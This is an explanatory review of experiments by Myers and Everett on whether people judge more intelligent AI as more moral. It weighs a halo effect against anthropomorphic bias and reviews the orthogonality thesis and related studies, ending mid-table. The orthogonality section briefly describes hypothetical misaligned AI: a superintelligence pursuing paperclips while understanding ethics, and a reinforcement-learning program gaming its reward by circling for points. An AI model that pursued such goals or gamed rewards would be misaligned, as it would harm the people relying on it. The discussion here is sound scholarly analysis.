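# Why people expect intelligent AI to be moral: halo effect or anthropomorphic bias

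## What does it mean to credit an intelligent machine with good character?

People tend to rate an artificial intelligence (AI) system as more moral when they learn that it is highly intelligent. We can call this the intelligence-to-morality inference: rating an agent as more moral because it was described as more intelligent. It may come from a halo effect, in which one good quality influences how people judge all the others, or from an anthropomorphic bias, in which people apply a belief about humans to machines. Psychologists have not settled which explanation is correct.

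Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, gave British participants a short description of an imaginary system called OmegaAI. In the description, experts had given OmegaAI a wide range of tests and found its intelligence extremely high on all of them, and independent testers had agreed. Participants had to assume that these assessments were entirely correct. Intelligence meant the ability to reason, understand the world, acquire knowledge and solve problems. Participants then rated how moral they thought OmegaAI was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

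The description gave no information about who had built OmegaAI, for what purpose, or how it had ever treated anyone. Participants who read that it had extremely high intelligence still gave it higher moral ratings than those who read that it had very low intelligence. This pattern recurs across the nine studies Myers and Everett ran, and it also appeared when the description was of a man called Tom.

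### Three senses of "moral"

The question put to participants doesn't specify what "moral" means, and the word could refer to at least three things. Moral competence is the ability to know moral norms, foresee good and bad outcomes, and justify actions. Moral motivation is caring about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. An agent has moral standing if others owe it consideration for its own sake.

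Myers and Everett's example of someone kicking a dog helps distinguish competence, motivation and moral standing. It takes competence to understand that a hard kick will hurt the dog, that the dog does not want it and that most people condemn it. It takes motivation to refrain from kicking for those reasons. Most people think the dog has moral standing, although nobody expects it to know a norm or defend its conduct. Whether people owe anything to a machine is a serious question, but one can answer it either way and still think the machine honest or ruthless. The inference from intelligence to morality concerns only competence and motivation.

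Moral competence depends on intelligence almost by definition, since knowing norms is a kind of knowledge and foreseeing harm is a kind of prediction. If participants meant only that a smarter OmegaAI would understand morality better, there would be little to explain. But moral motivation doesn't follow from intelligence in the same way. Myers and Everett point to psychopaths, some of whom are highly intelligent and can predict what others will call wrong without feeling any pull to avoid it. A single rating from 1 to 7 cannot show whether a participant had competence or motivation in mind, and Myers and Everett's general definition of morality included both the ability to make morally good decisions and caring about other people's welfare.

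In their later studies they therefore asked separate questions about competence and motivation. The three competence questions covered how much moral knowledge the agent has, whether it can predict when its actions might turn out well or badly, and whether it can explain why an action was right or wrong. The three motivation questions covered how concerned the agent is to avoid harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is. The fairness question fits the second group a little awkwardly because its wording mentions being unbiased and impartial, and a participant could describe a machine that way simply because it has no friends or relatives to favour.

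### Ability and intent

Social psychologists' long-standing account of how people judge each other gives some reason to find the inference from intelligence to good character surprising, because it places the two on separate dimensions. Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007) write in *Universal dimensions of social cognition* that people who meet a stranger need to know whether the stranger means well or ill, and whether the stranger can act on those intentions. Judgements of intent form a dimension called warmth, which includes friendliness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Judgements of ability form a second dimension, competence, which includes intelligence, skill and creativity. The paper reviews work from Bogdan Wojciszke's laboratory in which the two dimensions accounted for 82% of the variance in how people perceived everyday social behaviour.

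*Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* further divides the broad category of warmth into warmth in the narrow sense (friendly, empathetic) and morality (fair, honest). The distinction matters for machines because a chatbot could be friendly and still mislead its users.

Psychologists usually treat competence and warmth as separable. In a 1960s study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked undergraduates to sort 64 traits according to which were likely to occur in the same person. A statistical map of the answers showed two axes nearly at right angles, one running from socially good to socially bad and the other from intellectually good to intellectually bad. Stereotypes of social groups also separate the two qualities. Fiske and colleagues found that people in 19 nations saw the rich as smart but not nice, and older people as nice but not smart.

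What intelligence suggests about a person also seems to depend on warmth. Solomon Asch showed in 1946 that adding "warm" or "cold" to a list of traits changed the whole impression. An intelligent person who is warm comes across as wise, while one who is cold comes across as sly. Someone who knows only that OmegaAI is intelligent can't tell which impression fits, because they don't know whether it is warm or cold.

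Although warmth and competence are separable, people's ratings of them correlate positively, though modestly, when they judge individuals rather than groups. Fiske and colleagues attribute this to the halo effect. In a study of 200 trait terms, only warmth and competence predicted how favourably people evaluated someone overall, with weights of 0.58 and 0.42 respectively. People appear to use the same two dimensions for machines, since AI agents prompt social judgements similar to those that humans prompt, according to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*. Inferring OmegaAI's character from its intelligence therefore has some precedent in how people judge one another, even if the standard account treats ability and intent as different questions.

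### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Whether a machine's intelligence is any reason to expect good intentions from it is also a philosophical question, and the best-known answer is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, meaning that an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" might have more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends may be. On this view, a brilliant system could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to fill the universe with paperclips.

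Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", so long as the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. The words "more or less" are necessary because, as Armstrong concedes, the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay clever for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had to consult it. For machines that humans could actually build, Armstrong makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on what the final goals could be.

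These claims are about which agents are possible, not which are common. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but the two could still be correlated, even strongly. Intelligent machines might mostly behave well because their makers work to ensure it. Myers and Everett accept that more capable current systems tend to match human moral intuitions better, and they credit this largely to deliberate safety training.

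A participant who gives the intelligent OmegaAI a 5 and the unintelligent one a 3 has not contradicted Bostrom, since they may only think good character is more likely in the first case. Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting orthogonality, which such ratings can't establish by themselves, though they add that participants need not be rejecting the philosophical thesis. The thesis is relevant to whether the participants can treat intelligence as evidence of good character. Armstrong draws the practical conclusion that people can't assume a highly intelligent AI is moral and will have to find out its goals directly.

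An older tradition holds that reason leads to morality. Socrates argued that virtue is a form of knowledge and that no one does wrong knowingly, and Kant grounded moral agency in rationality. Moral realists, who believe that moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks of them, can argue that a more intelligent agent would be better at discovering those facts. If recognising a moral reason is enough to move a rational agent, it would also act on them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay, develops this argument with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The essay argues that the man is making a mistake and would see it if he had enough reasoning power. Similarly, it argues, a machine able to master calculus should be able to work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips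 are not. The essay is tentative and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds. Bostrom uses the same example to support the thesis. He argues that the man may be irrational but could still be superb at planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, defends the thesis by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A superintelligence (an AI vastly superior to humans in intellect) might write the best ethics papers and have no motivation to follow their recommendations. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to adopt a different goal, because doing so would normally mean fewer paperclips. Dung then considers moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be a duty necessarily has some motivation to do it. Combined with knowable moral facts, internalism seems to guarantee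 a moral superintelligence. These premises have considerable support among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% of whom leaned towards moral realism and 41% towards internalism in a 2020 survey. Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and goes on killing, the internalist will say that it never sincerely made the judgement, but this does not prevent the killing. Dung also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, lets engineers train a system to excel at almost any reward they specify, even a meaningless one, as when a game-playing program circles endlessly to collect points. Dung admits that it is an open question whether engineers would have the same freedom with a system that had a very wide range of real-world abilities.

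Dung's argument depends on the premise that something can motivate an agent only by serving goals the agent already has. The realist essay rejects this premise, arguing that humans have overcome some of their inborn desires through reflection. The dispute is unresolved, but it is almost entirely about motivation. Both sides can accept that a more intelligent machine would know more about morality, so a participant who credits OmegaAI with greater moral competence is making a fairly safe assumption. A participant who concludes from a test result that OmegaAI cares more about morality is taking a position that philosophers dispute. Dung also allows that intelligence and final goals might be independent in AI but not in humans. If so, an expectation that helps people judge each other could mislead them about machines.

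### Two explanations and their remedies

A halo effect occurs when a good or bad overall impression of a person, machine or other agent shifts the ratings of its individual traits. On this explanation, the test results make OmegaAI seem good in general, which raises its moral rating along with its other ratings.

Anthropomorphic bias here means applying to a machine the belief that intelligence and morality go together in humans. On this explanation, participants rate OmegaAI as more moral because they would expect an intelligent person to be more moral.

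Myers and Everett doubt that a simple halo effect can account for all their results, and they also see problems with the anthropomorphic explanation. They worry that people who expect smarter AI to be safer will see less need for the safety work that makes current systems behave acceptably. Correcting that expectation would require knowing where it comes from, so the choice between explanations matters in practice.

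If the cause is a halo effect, impressions unrelated to intelligence should also distort moral judgments. An attractive interface or a famous manufacturer could raise a system's moral rating much as a test score does, and a clumsy but harmless system would get less moral credit than it deserved. The remedy would be to keep people's general impression of a system from affecting their moral judgment, for instance by having them judge its character on separate evidence before they see its test results. Explaining how a machine gets its goals would probably help less, because a halo effect does not depend on beliefs about goals.

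If the cause is an anthropomorphic bias, people should make the error only with traits they think go together in humans, and it should do harm where those traits do not go together in machines. Explaining how machines differ from humans would then be more likely to correct the error. Bostrom argues that even an evolved alien might be expected to care about food, injury and its offspring, and a social species might also care about reputation, whereas an artificial mind need not care about any of these. A reader persuaded by this could still expect intelligent people to be decent but stop expecting it of software. Learning that OmegaAI was ugly or unpopular should weaken a halo effect, but it would not change the reader's belief about humans. Both processes might also operate together, in which case a remedy aimed at one would weaken the inference without removing it.

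## How good is the evidence that people infer morality from machine intelligence?

The halo effect and anthropomorphic bias are rival explanations of one finding, that people infer morality from machine intelligence, so choosing between them makes sense only if that finding is sound. Nearly all the direct evidence for it comes from one team. Myers and Everett ran nine experiments, four of which they call pilots, and asked participants about this in four ways. The results mostly agree, which is stronger evidence because the four ways of asking have different weaknesses.

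### The four designs

In Pilot A, 331 participants read what experts supposedly expect from AI in general. In the optimistic version, experts predict that AI will become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human". In the pessimistic version, they dismiss chatbots as just "repeating words back to us". Participants then rated how moral AI would be in the near future, meaning how far it would support ethical values that humans agree are important. The two versions differ in tone (admiring or scornful) as well as in predicted intelligence.

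In three studies, Myers and Everett described a particular system as high or low in intelligence. Pilot B (374 participants) used a test of vaccine research. In the high-intelligence version, OmegaAI finds a promising vaccine within minutes and experts call it a potential "game-changer". In the low-intelligence version, its answers make no biological sense and mention proteins that do not exist. Myers and Everett recognised that this mixed intelligence with benefit to humanity, because a machine that helps to cure disease may seem good for that reason alone, so they used general descriptions from then on. In Study 1a (695 participants) and Study 2a (353), people saw test results for OmegaAI or Tom that showed either extremely high or very low intelligence.

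Four studies used an augmentation design, in which participants rate a target, read that one of its traits has risen sharply, and rate it again. In Pilot C (362 participants), OmegaAI was at first comparable to ChatGPT. A breakthrough in machine learning then made it "astoundingly better at acquiring new knowledge" and, before long, "super intelligent". Pilot D (332) used a similar story about an early autonomous agent that was no better than existing chatbots and sometimes worse. In Study 1b (739) and Study 2b (362), the target started with very low intelligence. OmegaAI became more intelligent through machine learning, and Tom by taking a pill.

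In Study 3, 365 participants received the same story of a breakthrough but were asked directly how it would change each quality. They answered on a slider from -50 (drastically reduced) through 0 (remain the same) to 50 (drastically increased).

About 1,930 of these people, half the total, judged an AI's morality after reading about its intelligence. This count comes from the group sizes implied by the statistical tests in Myers and Everett's supplement, and it is still a large sample for an effect of this kind. Some of the other participants judged Tom, and others read about a target's morality and rated its intelligence, which also rose in most of the studies.

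### How far the moral ratings moved

The table gives the average ratings of the AI on scales from 1 to 7 and, in the last column, Cohen's d, a measure of effect size. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the studies that compared separate groups, d is the difference between the averages divided by the spread of the ratings. In the augmentation studies, it is the average change divided by the spread of the individual changes. Because the divisors differ, the values are not strictly comparable across designs.

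| Study | People rating the AI | Comparison | Rating | Lower intelligence | Higher intelligence | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 331 | Pessimistic or optimistic experts | Morality | 2.57 | 3.20 | 0.48 |
| Pilot B | 374 | Failure or success with a vaccine | Morality | 2.72 | 3.65 | 0.63 |
| Pilot C | 185 | Before and after augmentation | Morality | 3.22 | 3.46 | 0.22 |
| Pilot D | 185 | Before and after augmentation | Morality | 2.68 | 3.12 | 0.38 |
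| Study 1a | 146 | Very low or extremely high | Morality | 2.55 | 3.49 | 0.76 |
| Study 1b | 185 | Before and after augmentation | Morality | 2.43 | 3.54 | 0.78 |
| Study 2a | 166 | Very low or extremely high | Moral competence | 2.08 | 4.01 | 1.55 |
| Study 2a | 166 | Very low or extremely high | Moral motivation | 2.77 | 4.03 | 0.89 |
| Study 2b | 170 | Before and after augmentation | Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 1.52 |
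| Study 2b | 170 | Before and after augmentation | Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 1.07 |

Every comparison goes in the same direction, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the rise ranges from a quarter of a point in Pilot C to more than a point in Study 1b. Much of this variation probably comes from how much each description changed people's view of the machine's intelligence. In Pilot C, the average intelligence rating rose only from 4.92 to 5.87, because participants already thought a system like ChatGPT was fairly intelligent. In Study 1a, the two groups' average ratings differed by four points.

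The studies look more alike when the difference in moral ratings is divided by the difference in intelligence ratings. For each extra point of rated intelligence, moral ratings rose by between 0.20 and 0.32 of a point in Pilots C and D and Studies 1a and 1b, and by 0.33 in Pilot A. They rose by 0.51 in the vaccine study, as one would expect if participants were also rewarding OmegaAI for its usefulness. The comparison is crude because the wording of the questions changed between studies, but it suggests that the vaccine result overstates the effect of intelligence alone.

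The ratings are also low. On the general question about morality, even the more intelligent AI never reached 4, the middle of the scale. Myers and Everett also asked participants to compare the AI with the average person, on a scale from -3 to 3 where 0 means equal. In Study 1a, the highly intelligent OmegaAI scored -0.76 and the unintelligent one scored -1.51. In Study 1b, the scores were -0.54 and -1.62. It is therefore imprecise to say that people expect intelligent AI to be moral. Participants expected it to be more moral than unintelligent AI but less moral than the average person.

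It is also hard to tell where the difference comes from. Studies 1a and 2a compare extremely high intelligence with very low intelligence and have no group that read about an ordinary system. People might rate a highly intelligent machine as more moral than an ordinary one, or they might rate an unintelligent machine as less moral. Pilot C is the best guide because it was the only study that started from a system participants considered fairly intelligent, and there the gain was 0.24 of a point. The ordinary OmegaAI in Pilot C scored 3.22 for morality, much closer to the 3.49 of the highly intelligent version in Study 1a than to the 2.55 of the unintelligent one. This comparison is only suggestive, since different people gave these ratings in answer to differently worded questions, but low intelligence may lower a machine's morality rating more than high intelligence raises it.

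Pilot C comes closest to testing the worry that people will trust each new generation of AI because it is smarter than the last, but it has the weakest statistical support of the nine studies. Myers and Everett calculated that its data were about seven times as likely if the moral ratings had changed as if they had not. The corresponding figure for Study 1a was about 1,900.

### Understanding and caring

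The moral ratings in Studies 1a and 1b mix understanding morality with caring about it, so for the last three studies Myers and Everett replaced the general question with the separate questions about moral competence and moral motivation. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as OmegaAI's "ability to achieve whatever goal it is working towards". This is close to Bostrom's definition, and it excludes wisdom or good judgement about which goals to have.

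Both ratings still rose, competence by 1.93 points in Study 2a and 2.51 in Study 2b, and motivation by 1.26 and 1.75. In Study 3, participants expected the breakthrough to raise OmegaAI's moral competence by 19.45 on the slider (d = 1.25) and its moral motivation by 14.19 (d = 0.92). Across the three studies, the expected gain in motivation was about two-thirds to three-quarters of the expected gain in competence. Participants in Study 3 were asked explicitly what had happened as a result of the breakthrough, and they could have left the slider at zero. But the standard deviation for motivation was 15.45, slightly larger than the average, so some people expected a large improvement and others little or none.

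These are the most important results for the debate about orthogonality because they concern motivation, the part of morality that intelligence does not guarantee under the orthogonality thesis. They have two weaknesses.

One problem is that the lowest rating on the scale is ambiguous. Answering "not at all" when asked how concerned OmegaAI is to avoid harm could describe a ruthless machine or one that, like a toaster, can't be concerned about anything. A system with very low intelligence may be unable to recognise harm, and so unable to care about it. If that system becomes superintelligent, participants could raise their rating because it might now be able to care, without having any view on whether it would care about the right things. A scale from malicious through indifferent to benevolent would distinguish these cases. Studies 2a, 2b and 3 all have this problem because they used a very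 unintelligent system as the starting point or the comparison.

The other weakness is that the motivation score averages three answers, including one about fairness, and people may consider any efficient machine fair. A large rise in that answer could raise the average even if the other two changed less. The three answers did tend to be correlated. Cronbach's alpha, which measures the consistency of a set of questions and has a maximum of 1, was 0.78 in Study 2a and 0.69 in Study 3. Those values are adequate for three questions, but they don't show that all three answers rose equally.

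Oddly, intelligence raised ratings of the AI's moral motivation more than it raised general ratings of its morality. Going from very low to very high intelligence added 1.11 points to ratings of the AI as "moral" in Study 1b, while a similar change in Study 2b added 1.75 points for motivation alone. The motivation ratings were also higher relative to people. Participants in Study 2a rated the highly intelligent OmegaAI level with the average person on both competence and motivation, and those in Study 2b rated it slightly above, at 0.41 and 0.35. Perhaps people are reluctant to call a machine "moral" but will readily agree that it avoids harm and treats everyone alike. If so, the single general question understates how morally they expect an intelligent machine to behave. The new definition of intelligence may also have contributed, since Myers and Everett changed the definition and the questions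 at the same time.

### Hints in the wording

Participants in experiments often try to work out what the researchers want. Augmentation designs are vulnerable to this because people answer the same questions twice, with only one fact changed. A participant who notices may feel that the second answer should differ from the first. Study 3 goes further by having participants report the difference itself.

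Participants are less likely to guess the hypothesis when separate groups read the two descriptions, because nobody sees both. Pilots A and B and Studies 1a and 2a used separate groups, and their effects are at least as large as one would expect from the augmentation results. Guessing the hypothesis therefore can't account for the whole pattern.

Study 1a still gave participants a strong hint that intelligence should affect their answers. After describing the test results, the instructions told participants to report what they expected OmegaAI to be like "given" its high intelligence. Someone who sees no connection between intelligence and morality could give the same moral rating to any machine, and if everyone did so, the groups would not differ. But participants were told to base their answers on intelligence, and the description gave them nothing else to go on. The study leaves open how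 much weight people would give intelligence if they also had better evidence. Myers and Everett recommend studies in which participants watch an AI make decisions or play games that depend on trust.

### Who took part, and when

All the participants lived in the United Kingdom and came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was in the low forties. The archive record for the data, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026), dates the collection to 2023. The comparison with ChatGPT in Pilot C therefore refers to an early version, and participants had far less experience of chatbots than people have now. Three years of use could have made the inference stronger or weaker, but there is no obvious reason why they would have eliminated it.

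The pilots and main studies indirectly test whether experience with AI affects the inference. Myers and Everett asked participants how much they knew about AI, and in several studies also gave them a short quiz from the Pew Research Center. In Pilots A and B, the inference was about as strong among people who considered themselves knowledgeable as among those who did not. Study 1b likewise found no sign that knowledge affected moral ratings. But the quiz was too easy to distinguish an engineer from someone who reads the news. One question asked which of several customer-service tools uses AI, with a chatbot among the options, and most participants in Study 2b answered every question correctly.

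The sample sizes in the main paper's table add up to 3,913, but its abstract gives 3,895. The difference of 18 people doesn't affect the conclusions. The paper also describes all nine studies as preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. Study 1a is listed as an exception in one part of the supplement, but another part links to a preregistration for it. This looks like an editing error, but anyone relying on that study should check the registration.

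Exclusions may have biased the results of Study 1a, but probably not by enough to matter here. Myers and Everett recruited 4,500 people across the nine studies and excluded about 13% of them, mostly for failing attention checks. In Study 1a they recruited 850 and kept 695, including 146 who had read about OmegaAI's intelligence and 200 who had read about its morality. If the groups started out about equal, the intelligence conditions lost many more people. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if the people who leave are similar in each, so uneven losses can create a difference that the descriptions did not cause. In Study 1b, however, the corresponding groups were almost equal, at 185 and 187, and moral ratings rose slightly more than in Study 1a.

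### A negative correlation that misleads

Besides comparing averages, Myers and Everett checked whether participants who rated an AI as more intelligent also rated it as more moral. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Before any augmentation, the correlation was 0.24 in Pilot C and 0.31 in Pilot D. In Pilot A it was 0.40 among readers of the pessimistic narrative and 0.19 among readers of the optimistic one. These correlations are weaker evidence than the experiments, since a person who tends to choose high numbers will choose them for both questions.

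Study 1b seems to contradict the pattern. Before the augmentation, the correlation between intelligence and morality was -0.24 for the human target. For the AI it was 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero. Myers and Everett conclude that participants initially thought a more intelligent human would be less moral.

The way the researchers combined the groups offers a better explanation. Half of the participants who judged Tom had read that his intelligence was very low, and they rated him 2.24 for intelligence and 3.99 for morality. The other half had read that his morality was very low, and they rated him 3.61 for intelligence and 2.21 for morality. On a graph these would be two clusters, one with low intelligence and middling morality, the other the reverse. A line through both slopes downwards whatever the participants believed about the connection between intelligence and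 morality, because each half had read that a different trait was very low.

The published averages and standard deviations allow a rough check. If the two ratings were unrelated within each half, combining the halves would produce a correlation of about -0.41 for Tom. The actual correlation is less negative, which implies a positive correlation within the halves, of roughly 0.3 if it was the same in both. For OmegaAI, combining the halves would produce a correlation of about -0.13, but the observed correlation is 0.09, which again implies roughly 0.3 within the halves. These estimates are in line with the pilots. Calculating the correlation separately for each half from the archived data would settle the point, but Tom's negative correlation should not count as evidence that people distrust intelligence.

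### Evidence from other studies

No independent team seems to have published a direct replication. Several groups have measured related judgements of AI, mostly of its warmth, a broader dimension that includes morality.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, ran nine studies and found that people judge AI systems on both warmth and competence. People saw systems as warmer if their interests were aligned with human interests, and as more competent if they worked independently of human oversight. So people who know whose interests a machine serves have a better basis than its intelligence for judging its intentions.

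Research on trust confirms that people care about both an AI's performance and its morality, but it doesn't show that they infer one from the other. Myers and Everett cite 2026 work by Claessens and Everett, who asked people about AI in general and about 20 specific systems. Trust was higher when people thought a system performed well, and also when they thought it was ethical and sincere. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats morality and performance as two foundations of trust. The trust game in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* doesn't show that people infer one from the other either, because the researchers set the AI's warmth and competence separately and measured only trust.

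The closest independent experiment gave a mostly negative result. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026) compared how warm AI managers seemed when given high-competence or low-competence faces. Competence made a significant difference to warmth for male faces but not for female or neutral ones, and the researchers concluded that it had no reliable effect. Warmth was a side question in that experiment, and a face conveys competence very differently from a set of test results. The finding gives reason to doubt that any sign of ability is enough to make people infer morality, but it doesn't contradict Myers and Everett's results with explicit descriptions.

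Comparisons between existing systems are harder to interpret because the systems differ in many ways at once. *Humans Perceive Warmth and Competence in Large Language Models* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated language models, the systems behind chatbots, as more competent than humans but about equally warm. If people always inferred warmth from competence, one might expect them to rate the models as warmer too, although other beliefs about machines could offset this.

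Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from rocks to adult humans. Systems that seemed better at planning and self-control were also rated higher in moral agency, defined here as being able to do wrong and deserving to be held responsible for it. This connection was weaker for AI than for the other things. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, was among the AI systems rated highest for planning and self-control, but its moral agency rating was about the same as a chicken's. The self-driving car, which can hurt someone, was rated highest in moral agency of any AI. These ratings don't measure whether people infer goodness from intelligence, because something can be responsible for its actions without being good. They do show that people can consider a machine very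 capable but attribute almost no moral agency to it when its abilities have nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

*The silicon service spectrum*, a study of how people perceive chatbots, is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI seems more moral the more intelligent it is. Moderately competent models seemed warmest, while extremely competent and extremely incompetent ones seemed colder. Each of Myers and Everett's experiments compared only two levels of intelligence, so none could have detected such a curve. Taken together, their moral ratings rise from about 2.5 for a very unintelligent OmegaAI to 3.2 for one like ChatGPT and about 3.5 for a highly intelligent one, flattening towards the top but not falling. Warmth includes friendliness, so people may find a brilliant machine cold without thinking it less moral.

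## Do the ratings behave like a halo effect?

If a halo effect produces OmegaAI's higher moral ratings, the same good impression should make every other rating more favourable too. People should trust an intelligent OmegaAI more and fear it less. Myers and Everett asked about trust and danger in all nine studies. Those answers test the halo explanation better than the moral ratings do, because the moral ratings would also rise if people believed that intelligence brings morality.

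### Ratings that were too high and too even

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect after studying how employers and army officers rated the men under them. In a 1915 study of ratings from two large industrial companies, he found that estimates of a man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability correlated very highly, and all to about the same degree (Thorndike 1920, *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*). He concluded that the raters could not judge these qualities separately. They tended to think of each man "in general as rather good or rather inferior", and this general feeling influenced how they rated each quality.

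Army ratings had the same pattern. Ratings of physique correlated at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, although a man's build should have little to do with any of them. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for a single judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character.

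The link between intelligence and good character was therefore among the first examples of a halo effect. Intelligent cadets may really have had better characters, so the correlations with physique, which there was little reason to expect, were better evidence. Thorndike's correlations were only roughly equal, which matters for Myers and Everett's arguments against a halo.

### One instructor, two manners

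In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed experimentally that an overall impression can change how people judge traits they can observe for themselves. They filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a fairly strong accent. He was enthusiastic and respectful towards his students in one interview, but cold and distrustful in the other, where he said he set weekly quizzes because he couldn't rely on students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one version. They reported how much they would like him as a teacher and rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely irritating to extremely appealing.

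Students who saw the warm interview liked the man interviewed far more than students who saw the cold one did, with average ratings of 5.48 and 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most of the warm group also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found both irritating. The warm group was about equally divided on his accent, but a large majority of the cold group disliked it.

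The instructor might have smiled more when he was being friendly, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so the overall impression probably caused the original difference in those ratings. The silent films couldn't show whether his accent differed between versions.

The students seemed unaware of this influence. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether liking or disliking the instructor had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold interview said these traits had made them like him less, but their dislike had probably lowered their ratings of the traits.

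Nisbett and Wilson distinguish this strong halo effect, in which people misjudge a trait even though they have enough information to assess it independently, from a weak one, in which they fill in traits they know little about. For example, voters may assume that a friendly politician who avoids the issues has agreeable views on them. *From Halo to Conditioning and Back Again* (Rougier, De Houwer and colleagues, 2023) defines the halo effect as the influence of a positive characteristic on dimensions for which people have no information, which fits the weak version.

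Myers and Everett's participants knew nothing about how OmegaAI had treated anyone, so their moral ratings could show only a weak halo, in which people infer traits they have no information about. Nisbett and Wilson describe this as a deduction from the theory that "nice people tend to have nice attributes". Anthropomorphic bias is also a deduction about something people don't know, but it starts from the narrower belief that intelligent humans tend to be moral. The halo effect should therefore lead people to infer more of OmegaAI's other unknown traits than anthropomorphic bias would.

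The answers in Study 3 also fit a weak halo better than a strong one. Nisbett and Wilson thought that a strong halo probably depends on people not noticing it, because anyone who could judge a trait independently would want to. In Study 3, participants openly said that becoming more intelligent would make OmegaAI more moral. Someone who believes that good qualities go together could easily give that answer, and so could someone with a more specific belief about intelligence.

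### Real connections between traits

A correlation between two ratings isn't enough to show a halo effect. In 1981, William Cooper distinguished true halo, the actual correlation between the traits, from illusory halo, the extra correlation that raters add. Nisbett and Wilson point out that ratings can also correlate because raters have different tastes. A football player may like hearty, muscular men and also find them handsome, while a drama student may feel the same way about witty, lean men. Across many raters, liking would then correlate with ratings of looks even if neither judgement had influenced the other.

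Raters can also add an assumed connection between traits to a real one. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, Berman and Kenny (1976) found that people's assumptions about which traits go together affected how they rated others, both immediately and after a delay. The bias was about the same size at different levels of actual correlation between the traits.

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Study 1a randomly assigned each participant a description of OmegaAI, so differences in taste should have balanced out between the groups. OmegaAI is also imaginary, so it has no real character for participants to detect. But Myers and Everett acknowledge that more capable AI systems do currently tend to match human moral intuitions better, and a participant who had noticed this could have expected the same of OmegaAI without any halo effect.

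Knowing that someone is competent can also make them seem less warm. Charles Judd and colleagues reported in 2005 that when they described one of two groups as more competent, participants tended to rate it as less warm. This compensation effect seems to arise mainly when people compare two targets. Each of Myers and Everett's participants judged only one, which may have made a halo effect more likely. But the augmentation studies invited people to compare OmegaAI with how it was before, and its moral ratings still rose. Compensation could have limited that rise, but it can't have outweighed whatever caused it.

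### A model of a pure halo

A simple model, not taken from any of the studies discussed here, makes it easier to check which results a halo effect can explain. It assumes a pure halo, meaning that information about one trait can affect the rating of another only through the overall impression.

Suppose that good news about trait i improves the global impression by an amount a(i). Each unit of improvement then changes the rating of trait j by b(j). The total effect of the news on the other trait is

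spillover from i to j = a(i) × b(j).

A halo effect can raise one rating more than the other, because traits differ in how much they affect the overall impression and how much it affects them. Suppose news that an AI is highly intelligent improves people's impression of it by 2 units, and each unit adds 0.5 points to its moral rating. The moral rating then rises by 1 point. If news that the AI is highly moral improves the impression by 3 units, but each unit adds only 0.2 points to its intelligence rating, that rating rises by 0.6 points.

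The model does rule out some results. Danger is undesirable, so b(danger) should be negative, and good news that raises trust ratings should lower danger ratings. The ratio of the two changes should also be the same whatever the news is about. If news about intelligence and news about morality raise trust ratings by the same amount, they must have improved the global impression equally, so they should lower danger ratings equally.

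The table gives the changes in ratings of the AI, calculated from the averages in Myers and Everett's supplement. A dash means the study had no group that read about the AI's morality.

| Study | Higher intelligence: change in morality | Change in trust | Change in danger | Higher morality: change in intelligence | Change in trust | Change in danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | +0.63 | +0.54 | +1.03 | – | – | – |
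| Pilot B | +0.93 | +1.53 | -0.32 | – | – | – |
| Pilot C | +0.24 | -0.18 | +0.83 | +0.12 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| Pilot D | +0.44 | +0.41 | +0.89 | +1.58 | +0.79 | +0.15 |
| Study 1a | +0.94 | +1.59 | +0.01 | +0.61 | +1.58 | -0.68 |
| Study 1b | +1.11 | +1.80 | +0.02 | +0.99 | +2.10 | -1.28 |
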